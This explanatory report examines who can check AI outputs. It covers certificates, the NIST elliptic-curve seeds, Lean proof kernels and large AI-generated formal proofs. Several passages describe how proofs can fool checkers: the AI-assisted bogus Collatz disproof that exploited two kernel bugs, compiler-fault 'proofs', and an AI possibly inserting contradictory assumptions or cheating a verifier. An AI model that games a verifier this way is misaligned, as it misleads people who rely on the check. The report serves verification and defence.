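# Who Can Run a Check on an AI Output: Expertise, Access and Public Verifiability

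## What a check is and what it takes to run one

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, design molecules, make forecasts and produce software, and somebody has to check whether the results are right. Anyone with a laptop can run some of these checks. Others require a specialist, a laboratory, confidential records or access to the AI model itself. These requirements limit how many people can catch an error, and how many of those people are independent of the company that built the system. Mathematicians, cryptographers, chemists and AI evaluators have all met this problem, mostly under different names, so this report needs a few common terms.

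An *output* is whatever the AI system produces. A *claim* is a statement about the output that is either true or false. A *check* is a procedure that takes an output and a claim about it and returns accept or reject. The definition includes the claim because one output can carry many claims, and a check that settles one may have no bearing on the others. For example, the user of an AI-written sorting program might claim that it runs without crashing, that it sorts every possible list correctly, or that it has no security hole. A check can also accept a false claim. Someone who sees the program sort a thousand lists correctly will probably accept the claim that it sorts every list, but it may still fail on the next one.

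The *able checkers* are the people or organizations who have everything needed to run a given check. A *public check* is one that needs no secret, permission or rare skill, so any outsider can repeat it.

### Hard to find, easy to check

One way to check that 8,633 is the product of two smaller whole numbers is to divide it by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), which leaves a remainder 23 times before 89 goes in exactly. Someone given the pair 89 and 97 needs only one multiplication: 89 × 97 = 8,633. The pair is a small example of a certificate, which the MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) define as a short, quick-to-check object that witnesses a claim.

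The multiplication settles only the claim as stated. Checking whether 89 and 97 are prime is a separate and slightly longer task, which requires dividing each by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Larger primes are unnecessary because the next one, 11, has a square greater than 97.

The gap between finding factors and checking them becomes enormous with bigger numbers. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on products of two primes, and at the sizes the US government approves, these products have more than 900 decimal digits. A laptop can multiply the two primes in an instant, but no published method lets ordinary computers recover them from the product in any practical time. The belief that this is hard is well supported, but nobody has proved it. Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the difficulty of the problems underlying public-key cryptography in general remains an open question.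 A better method can suddenly make a search much shorter. For example, there is a quick way to factor 8,633: the next square above it is 93² = 8,649, the difference is 16 = 4², and so 8,633 = (93 − 4)(93 + 4). Anyone who knows this trick, which goes back to Fermat, skips the 23 failed divisions. The check is the same single multiplication either way, and the person who runs it need not know how the factors were found.

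Many claims about AI outputs have no certificate of this kind. A forecast of next year's rainfall has to wait for the year.

### The five requirements

A check can require competence, meaning the knowledge to carry out the steps and interpret the result. It can require equipment, such as computing power or a measuring instrument, and the data or object itself, such as patient records, a vial of powder or a model's weights. It can also require permission, even for someone who already has the data. For example, a hospital may hold records that the law does not let it use for this purpose. A check also takes time or money, though sometimes very little.

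These requirements partly substitute for one another. A checker with money can hire a statistician and rent a computer, but cannot buy a confidential file from an owner who refuses to release it.

An able checker must have the competence, the equipment, the data, the permission and the time or money all at once, so there can never be more able checkers than there are people or bodies who meet the condition that the fewest meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company claims its AI system predicts a dangerous infection from hospital records. Five thousand research groups know enough statistics to test the claim and own a suitable computer, but only three of them can get suitable records, and privacy rules let just one of those three use the records for such a test, so there is one able checker. Training another five thousand groups in statistics would add none, but changing the privacy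 rules could raise the number to three.

The number of checkers able to run a check can't exceed the number who meet the scarcest requirement. It may be lower, because a checker who meets one requirement may not meet another. The only body with permission, for example, might lack a statistician. Anyone who wants more able checkers has to work out which requirement is limiting the number before spending effort on the rest.

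### Running, understanding and convincing

Checking an output doesn't require understanding why it is right, and people often do one without the other. A child with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 without knowing why factoring is hard. Freer and Subramanian describe the same separation in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a proof). They say that once a theorem is in the shared library, other users can build on it with full confidence even if they don't fully understand its proof. Conversely, a mathematician may understand the idea of a proof, and see why the theorem ought to be true, without having checked each line for mistakes.

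Someone who runs a check in private has evidence for herself, but a third party has only her report of it. If the check is public, the third party can repeat it instead of relying on her honesty. If it needed a secret file, the third party must either trust her or find other evidence that she ran it properly.

### A worked example: the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 an AI model at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, answered a roughly 25-year-old open question about widely used encryption. Although the answer was hard to find, it is very easy to check.

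Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the traffic on the web. The US standard curves at issue have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

where p is a fixed prime and "mod p" means that only remainders after division by p count. A user's private key is a whole number k. The public key is the point on the curve that results from adding a fixed starting point to itself k times, under a special rule for adding points. Going from k to the point is easy. Going back from the point to k is the discrete logarithm problem, and the security of the system depends on its being hard. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, nearly every value of b should give a secure curve as far as anyone knows, but in principle somebody could engineer a b that gives a weak one.

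The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the curves in 2000 with a safeguard against this. Each curve came with a *seed*, an arbitrary string of 20 bytes. A standard procedure runs the seed through SHA-1, a hash function that scrambles its input, and derives b from the result, so nobody could pick a convenient b and work backwards to a seed. Anyone could check the curves from the start by repeating the step from seed to b, and the curves passed.

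That check did not test the claim people doubted. The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the NSA did not explain them. Someone free to choose seeds can hash a great many, examine the resulting curves, and keep one with a flaw known only to herself. People suspected the NSA of creating a backdoor this way. The suspicion had a precedent, since the NSA did plant a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Most practitioners were still not worried. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the method would work only if weak curves were fairly common, and that outside researchers would then almost certainly have found them.

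In 2014, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein emailed Jerry Solinas of the NSA to ask about the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves. Solinas replied that he had made them by hashing a humorous English message, whose wording he had forgotten. In another recollection, the phrase was something like "Jerry deserves a raise." Solinas died in early 2023. That October, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize of $12,288 for finding the phrase, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* listed the seeds to match and allowed any method, including guesswork, brute force or finding an old backup. The method didn't matter because hashing the correct answer would reproduce the seeds.

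The NIST elliptic curve seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator on Unix computers, and not from the phrase people had been looking for. Somebody had set the generator's starting value from the clock. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes, after an Anthropic employee gave it the problem without mentioning the phrase theory.

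A generator like drand48 only appears random. It repeatedly replaces a number X with (25,214,903,917 × X + 11) mod 2⁴⁸, so the same starting value always yields the same stream. The starting value here was the time, in seconds since the beginning of 1970. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the procedure to test Anthropic's answer. His program starts the generator from a given time, draws bytes one by one, treats each run of 20 as a candidate seed, and rejects those that do not give a valid curve. For the curve P-256, the starting value is 871696354, which is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The 1,842nd candidate, which begins C49D, is the seed NIST published. Six starting times between May 1997 and April 1998 reproduce ten published seeds, including all five in the bounty.

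An outsider can repeat this today in minutes, using the published seeds and a laptop, without anyone's permission. Valsorda's code is public, and a reader who distrusts it can write a short program of her own. She can see whether the 1,842nd block of 20 bytes matches without knowing what an elliptic curve is. Understanding why the program passes over most of the earlier blocks does take curve mathematics, though off-the-shelf software now does in minutes the calculations that were state of the art in 1997. By contrast, to check a developer's claim that a molecule proposed by an AI system blocks an enzyme, somebody has to make the molecule and measure its effect in a laboratory. When a company announces its model's score on a private test, an outsider who has neither the questions nor the model cannot check the score at all.

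The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶, and no published seed in Valsorda's results lies beyond the 7,026th candidate, a little under 2¹³. Searching that many candidates for every second would cover about 2³⁹ in total. A 20-byte string has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, so the chance of hitting the P-256 seed by accident is about 1 in 2¹²¹, and nine other seeds also match. Valsorda had hoped for a reassuring answer and thought the speculation harmful, but this matters little because Bernstein, who designed a competing curve and had pressed the doubts about the NSA's seeds, can run the same program and will see the same bytes.

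Rerunning the procedure can show that the seeds came from a clock, but concluding that there is no backdoor takes a further argument. Valsorda found that the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and he could not explain why the rest were missing, so someone might have been choosing among them. He therefore assumed the worst case, in which the NSA could pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 usable candidates after it. That would have given it about 2³⁰ options. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weak curve that used 2⁷⁰ options. The 2³⁰ limit rules out that method and leaves room only for a flaw so common that Koblitz and Menezes's argument applies.

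The curves could be weak even if the argument about the backdoor is sound. In early December 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to newer, "post-quantum" encryption, citing discoveries by AI companies that it did not describe. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that 256-bit curves are likely broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He included both P-256 and Bernstein's Curve25519, which has no NSA seed. Less than two months earlier, he had been recommending the NIST curves. An attack on 256-bit curves in general would have nothing to do with where the seeds came from, so the bytes still match.

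Outsiders have no check to run on the December claim. Hurst read the same advisory with less alarm, because the NSA's older guidance already favoured the algorithms that Valsorda took as a clue, but he conceded that the public wording could not show which of them was right. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that he had been briefed, that the matter was urgent and that he could not give the details. Prince told readers to assume that RSA was affected too. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, citing the *Financial Times*, wrote that it was not. Prince may have seen excellent evidence, but until somebody publishes the discovery, his readers cannot examine it and have to decide whom to believe.

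## Proof kernels: checks that need only a computer

Unlike Prince's readers, who have to decide whether to believe him, a reader of a formal proof can check it herself. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) uses "formal proof" to mean a mathematical proof in which every step has been checked, all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In theory a person could check it by hand, but there are so many steps that people leave it to a proof assistant.

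Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code.

### How a kernel checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a *type*, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, called a *proof term*. Suppose the statement is that 7 is odd, meaning that some whole number k satisfies 7 = 2k + 1. One proof term for this is a pair containing the number 3 and a proof that 7 = 2 × 3 + 1. The kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects every proof, confirms that 3 is a whole number. It then substitutes 3 for k to get the equation the second part must prove, computes that the right-hand side is 7, and accepts the term. If the pair contained 2 instead of 3, the right-hand side would be 5 and the kernel would reject the term.

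Longer proofs use functions. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a term applies this function to an object, the kernel determines what the object proves and accepts the step only if it proves A. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) sets out the core of the language with only six kinds of expression, including variables, functions, applications of functions and references to earlier theorems. The rules for introducing new kinds of mathematical object are more complicated, and several of the kernel's bugs have involved them.

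Hardly anybody writes long proof terms by hand. A mathematician or an AI system writes short commands called tactics, and a part of Lean called the elaborator expands them into a term. The AI system may try ten thousand bad ideas first, or even try to cheat. Neither it nor the elaborator has to be reliable, because the kernel examines only the final term.

This design follows the *de Bruijn criterion*, which requires that a program small enough for a person to inspect be able to check every proof the system produces. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the early proof assistant Automath in the 1960s. A specialist can read a kernel, though nobody could read all the software and AI computation behind a large modern proof. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a kernel, but only a few experts can tell whether its code is right.

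Those experts can also write a second kernel from the same rules. Lean can export a proof as a plain data file that other kernels can read. Lean source code can contain programs that run during compilation, and a malicious one could tamper with the kernel running beside it. Checking the exported file avoids this risk because the file contains only data.

Whether the kernel accepts a proof also depends on the axioms, the statements that a proof may assume without proving. Someone could cheat by adding the desired theorem as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, and ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, so any other axiom on the list is a warning sign.

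### What the Kepler referees could not do

Hales turned to formal proof after human referees could not fully check his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. He announced the proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson, in 1998. It combined some 300 pages of text with a very large computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who worked on it for years. Their head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations because they had run out of energy. The journal published the paper in 2005 without the full certification it had wanted.

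By then Hales had started a project to write the whole proof formally. He and his collaborators finished it in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. It took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. That work put the proof in a form that a kernel could check, so checking it again takes only machine time.

Since then, AI has made formal proofs quick to write as well. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced on 4 September 2026, has 13 million lines, and Hales reports that the project generated them in 11 days. The machine time needed to check a library begins to matter at that size.

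### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the well-understood "trivial" ones, has real part 1/2. The function's zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge also proved the same kind of statement for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

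Alpöge released the proof as Lean code, with no paper for referees to review. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that a prose version had run past 250,000 pages, that Alpöge chose not to publish it, and that he said openly he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 modules, one file each, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the library. Nobody could explain the proof from end to end, so at first people had to rely entirely on the mechanical check to judge whether it was correct.

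Sutherland (2026), at MIT, posted results the same day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, from checks he ran with an AI coding agent. All the modules compiled without errors. The five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib that the proof used matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition there. The kernel checks came next. The times below refer to 20 November. A thread is one of the streams of instructions that a processor runs in parallel.

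| Kernel | What it examined | Result at 22:05 UTC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | every compiled module | accepted | finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, written in Rust | the full export | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, written in Lean | the full export | accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, written in Lean | every compiled module | accepted | finished about 21:55 UTC |
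| Lean's official kernel | the full export | still running | one thread only |

Five modules initially hit lean4lean's default step limit but passed once Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron (a related kernel) that came with Lean declined the file because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Declining is a separate outcome from accepting or rejecting, and it is not evidence against a proof. A newer build of con-leche supported this kind of definition and accepted the file.

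Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean library. Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* as whether the theorem written in Lean means the same as the one in ordinary mathematical language, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that theorem, and whether the proof depends on a kernel bug. On 21 November, the software's maintainers answered all four in the proof's favour and declared full confidence in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file.

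Their statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that checked the export. Maier wrote that, a day later, this kernel's runs on the full export had not yet produced a result. The two accounts are not quite consistent, but the discrepancy matters little because the official kernel had already accepted every module in compiled form and a much shorter proof soon replaced the file in question.

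Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted the shorter proof on 25 November. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports checks of both versions at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein had already compiled the original, listed its axioms and run it through two kernels, with no errors. He then ran the short version through six kernels, including two builds of the official one, and all six accepted it in a five-hour run. He ran the six-kernel check without a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that stops the code being checked from interfering with anything else, because Waterloo's cluster did not allow one. Sutherland's runs inside a sandbox gave the same result.

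### Who has a big enough computer?

An outsider can repeat the check of the original proof without a secret or anyone's approval, but she needs a computer with a lot of memory. Sutherland's export is a 7.7-gigabyte download that unpacks to 61.6 gigabytes, and he estimates that the complete procedure takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. Running con-leche alone takes about 50 gigabytes of memory, while most laptops have 16 or 32. Processing power is a much smaller obstacle. Con-leche's run used about three and a half hours of thread time, so a desktop with eight threads and enough memory would finish in about half an hour if the work divided evenly.

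The outsider doesn't have to trust Sutherland to use his download. If he had altered the file, either the kernel would reject it or the file would contain another valid proof of the same theorem. She can generate the much smaller file of statements herself from Mathlib. She needs to compile the source only to confirm that this proof came from Alpöge's library.

Compiling is the most demanding step. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, gives the build time of the original as 21 hours on a high-end machine rented from Amazon. Buzzard ran into the same obstacle with the Fermat proof, as he recounts in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, his blog about Lean. Anthropic had asked him to look at its 13 million lines. He downloaded them, put them in a sandbox in case the code did something harmful, tried to compile them, and very quickly ran out of memory. He told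 the company that he could make no claims about its work until he saw the code compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he compiled the code there.

Buzzard, one of the best-known people in formal mathematics, had the expertise and the code to run the check but lacked the equipment. He borrowed it from Anthropic, the company whose claim he was checking. In principle a lender could rig a machine to display a false success, but there is no sign of that here, and the check could have run on other hardware. Cloud companies rent out comparable machines by the hour, and at a rough guess a day-long build would cost a few hundred dollars at most. A university department could easily afford that, but a curious schoolteacher probably could not and would have to rely on someone who had run the check.

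The short version of the Riemann proof brought the check within reach of a good home computer. Jay reports that it builds in one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, provided Mathlib is already compiled. An earlier project by outside volunteers, rh-trim, tried to shrink the original by deleting everything that the final theorems did not use, but this could remove only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. Shortening the proof took a complete rewrite, which Anthropic's staff did with Claude.

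Other libraries are growing faster than people are trimming them. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura mentions one repository of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and concedes that the current way of running outside kernels does not scale that far. At the Riemann library's ratio of export size to lines, a billion lines would produce a file of about 3.5 terabytes. His team wants more compact files, and checkers that can recheck only what has changed. Without such improvements, far fewer people will be able to check the biggest libraries in full.

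People may also leave work unchecked even when they are able to check it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. When Buzzard wrote on 12 November, people had not yet applied his four questions to many of these, although nothing prevented them from doing so.

### The bugs of July and August

A *soundness bug* in a kernel lets it accept a proof of something false. A single one can make any statement provable, because a contradiction implies every statement. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4 added features to the kernel for speed, and these introduced some bugs. People found very few of them for years, but in the summer of 2026 they found a series within weeks, largely because AI models had become good at looking for them.

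On 22 July the developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's official kernel and nanoda, the main independent kernel, both accepted the disproof.

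The disproof was bogus, and *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how it got past both. Lean lets users define a type in terms of itself, for instance a tree as a node holding a list of smaller trees. To handle such a *nested* type, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the type's contents did not use a parameter, this construction dropped it, and the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. A nonsensical expression there could lead to a contradiction.

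The independent kernel, nanoda, did check that position, but it had a separate bug. When an expression extracted one component from a compound object, nanoda failed to verify the name of the object's type. The fake proof filled the unchecked position with an expression that nanoda would wrongly accept. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, a week before the Lean bug was reported, so only an out-of-date nanoda accepted the fake proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report. Three days after Kumar published, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour later.

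Adding a second kernel gives much better protection against honest mistakes, since an ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs at once. But an attacker who knows of one bug in each kernel can build a proof that exploits both, which is why the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) urged people who deal with possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

Two kernels can also share a mistake, and neither of the outside kernels, lean4lean and nanoda, was safer in every case. lean4lean had the Collatz bug too, because its treatment of these types was ported from the official kernel. A bug fixed in August affected both the official kernel and nanoda. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must forbid extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, someone could extract 0 from one proof and 1 from another proof of the same statement,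 and 0 would equal 1. The kernel enforces this ban by testing whether an object is a proof, but in some odd cases the test got stuck and returned "no", so the kernel allowed the extraction. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records that nanoda accepted the resulting bogus proof and that the developers believed lean4lean did not have the bug.

Other faults were in the software that Lean's logic runs on. Lean counts the references to each object in memory, and an attacker could make that count overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean would then release memory still in use, which the attacker could use to work towards a false theorem. Old versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers, also contained bugs that could produce wrong results. Nanoda was safe from both problems because it uses neither Lean's memory system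 nor GMP.

Some people proposed restricting the features of Lean that let a program pass definitions straight to the kernel, since the Collatz exploit depended on them. In his postmortem, de Moura called this misguided. An attacker could write the compiled files directly, or alter the computer's memory, without using those features. The kernel has to catch bad terms whatever produced them. Exporting the proof protects against some of these attacks but not all. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) sorts the summer's kernel fixes and lists two bugs that still worked after export, including the Collatz one.

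### Proving the checker correct

The Lean team strengthened the official kernel and encouraged outsiders to write more kernels. By early December, the public Lean Kernel Arena had 36 checkers (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). But Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, thought the real remedy was a checker with a proof that it would never accept a false theorem.

His first attempt was a checker that justified each of its steps in a simpler logical system. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical. He then created con-leche, a kernel that needs only one proof, which covers every run. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under his close supervision, and Lean began shipping the kernel in October.

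The theorem about con-leche is that everything the checker accepts has a model in set theory. The model interprets each type as a set and each term as a member of the set for its type. A false statement corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a false statement, that proof would have to be a member of the empty set, which is impossible. The theorem covers the code as well as the logic, so it rules out programming errors like the one behind the Collatz disproof. The checker is still fast, and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

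An accept from con-leche still depends on several other things, including the consistency of the set theory used in the model. The proof about con-leche assumes this consistency, which few mathematicians doubt. It has to assume something from outside Lean because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

The official Lean kernel, whose bugs prompted the work, also checked the proof about con-leche. The circularity is limited because a bug in that kernel would matter only if the proof depended on it, and other kernels can recheck the proof.

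Another dependency is the software that turns con-leche's source code into a running program. The theorem is about the source code, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime system could still make the program run incorrectly. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes such a fault. When extracting a one-character piece of text at an extremely distant position, Lean's compiled code returned the entire text, whereas the logical definition of the same operation gives an empty one. These results contradict each other, which allows a two-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was not in any kernel. The proof used a command that makes Lean accept the compiled program's answer without checking it, and this adds a fourth name to the list of axioms. The Riemann proof was built with Lean 4.33.1, which still had this fault, but the list for its five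 theorems shows only the standard three axioms.

To guard against compiler faults, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs' compilers have little in common, so a compiler error that affected one program would probably not affect the other in the same way. Both programs accepted the original Riemann proof. The processors and the operating system must still be trusted, although people repeated the check on many different machines.

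A kernel checks only that a term proves the theorem written in the file. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's file is identical to the one named the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, but a person has to read Mathlib's definition and judge whether it matches what Riemann meant.

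## Reading the formal statement: the part that still needs an expert

A theorem's name doesn't affect whether Lean's kernel accepts its proof. A programmer could give the name RiemannHypothesis to the statement 1 + 1 = 2, and Lean would accept a proof of it. For some theorems, a reader can catch such a mismatch by studying the formal statement for a few minutes. For others, a specialist has to work through thousands of lines of definitions, and sometimes nobody has done so.

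### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In his November post on Xena, Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that seems to state it. The first line, `import Mathlib`, loads the library. The next, `def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=`, introduces a name for the statement that follows ("Prop" is short for proposition). The last line is the statement itself:

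`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and the arrow means "implies". In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ.

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the two sides are equal. Lean still compiles the code because it only defines the statement and does not try to prove it. Adding the condition that a, b and c are not 0 fixes the statement.

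This mistake would soon be noticed, since any attempt to prove the statement would fail. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone required a, b and c to be greater than 0 and less than 1. No natural numbers meet both conditions, so the theorem would hold automatically and its proof would take a line or two. On the Lean community's discussion forum, Rute (2025) warned that an AI system could do something similar by placing contradictory assumptions just before a theorem, though he said such tricks had been rare so far.

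Lean's conventions cause other mistakes. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that translates "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the kind of number. Lean may then treat the numbers as natural numbers, for which division rounds down, making the statement 3/2 = 1 provable.

Some differences between a paper and its Lean version are legitimate. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), about a result in quantum complexity theory, includes a checklist for comparing the two. An auditor looks for extra assumptions, weakened conclusions and changed quantifiers, such as "for some" in place of "for all". These normally make the Lean statement unfaithful, but the checklist has a separate category for an extra assumption that appears mathematically necessary. The condition that a, b and c are not 0 would belong there if a paper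 had left it unstated.

### From one line to thousands

The Riemann hypothesis takes up about one line in Mathlib: for every complex number s, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The first exclusion removes the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The "+ 1" is there because n can be 0. The second exclusion removes s = 1, the only point where the zeta function has no value. Lean's functions have to return something everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a placeholder value there.

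The statement is short because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project behind this part of the library. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which a badly wrong definition would probably have hindered. The article came out sixteen months before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement carefully.

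People refer to Alpöge's other four theorems as the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but Maier points out that this name often covers broader families of functions than the Dirichlet L-functions in the Lean file. Someone who read only the name could think Alpöge had proved more than he did.

The Hodge conjecture is much harder to state. It is the claim that certain features of the shape of spaces defined by polynomial equations come from smaller spaces of the same kind inside them. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of it, submitted to a collection of conjectures run by Google DeepMind. The statement needs definitions that Mathlib does not yet have, so it relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

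The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced that its AI system had formally proved the theorem. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

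This evidence is good for ruling out definitions that omit a group they should cover. If the library's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, actually described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and the proof would fail. But if a definition were so loose that it covered groups it should not, the list would be too long, and the claim would still be provable, perhaps much more easily. Somebody has to read or test the definitions to find a mistake of this kind.

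Checking this step takes someone who can read Lean and knows the mathematics. Any mathematician competent in Lean can spot the error in the false Fermat statement, but far fewer could check a formal statement about the sporadic groups.

### What OpenAI's Lean files state

OpenAI's October release shows how easily a reader can assume too much from Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the release covered 372 problems and that the company withdrew three papers for errors within 24 hours. None of the three had Lean code, and Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error.

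By Buzzard's count, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, roughly one in eight, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. Some of the files prove only intermediate results, and Buzzard's impression was that the company had published before finishing all the formalizations.

One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers this corollary impressive in itself, but it is not the full conjecture. Someone who compiled the file without reading the statement might think Lean had confirmed the whole paper.

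A missing theorem is fairly easy to notice. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the release's papers differ from their Lean code in subtle or significant ways, but gives no count. Buzzard later wrote that he had no reason to expect the untested files to fail his four questions. Both remarks can be true, because a paper and its code can prove the same theorem by different arguments.

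### The Navier–Stokes dispute

This happened with OpenAI's most famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI proved that their solutions can "blow up", or stop being smooth, after a finite time. It released a paper together with a Lean formalization. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the formalization does not guarantee that the paper's argument is correct.

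Their reasoning starts from how an AI system produces such code. Given a formal theorem and a written proof, the system writes a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, submits it to the kernel, and revises it until the kernel accepts it. No step compares the two proofs. If the written proof contains a mistake, the kernel will reject a faithful translation, so the system can succeed only by finding a different argument.

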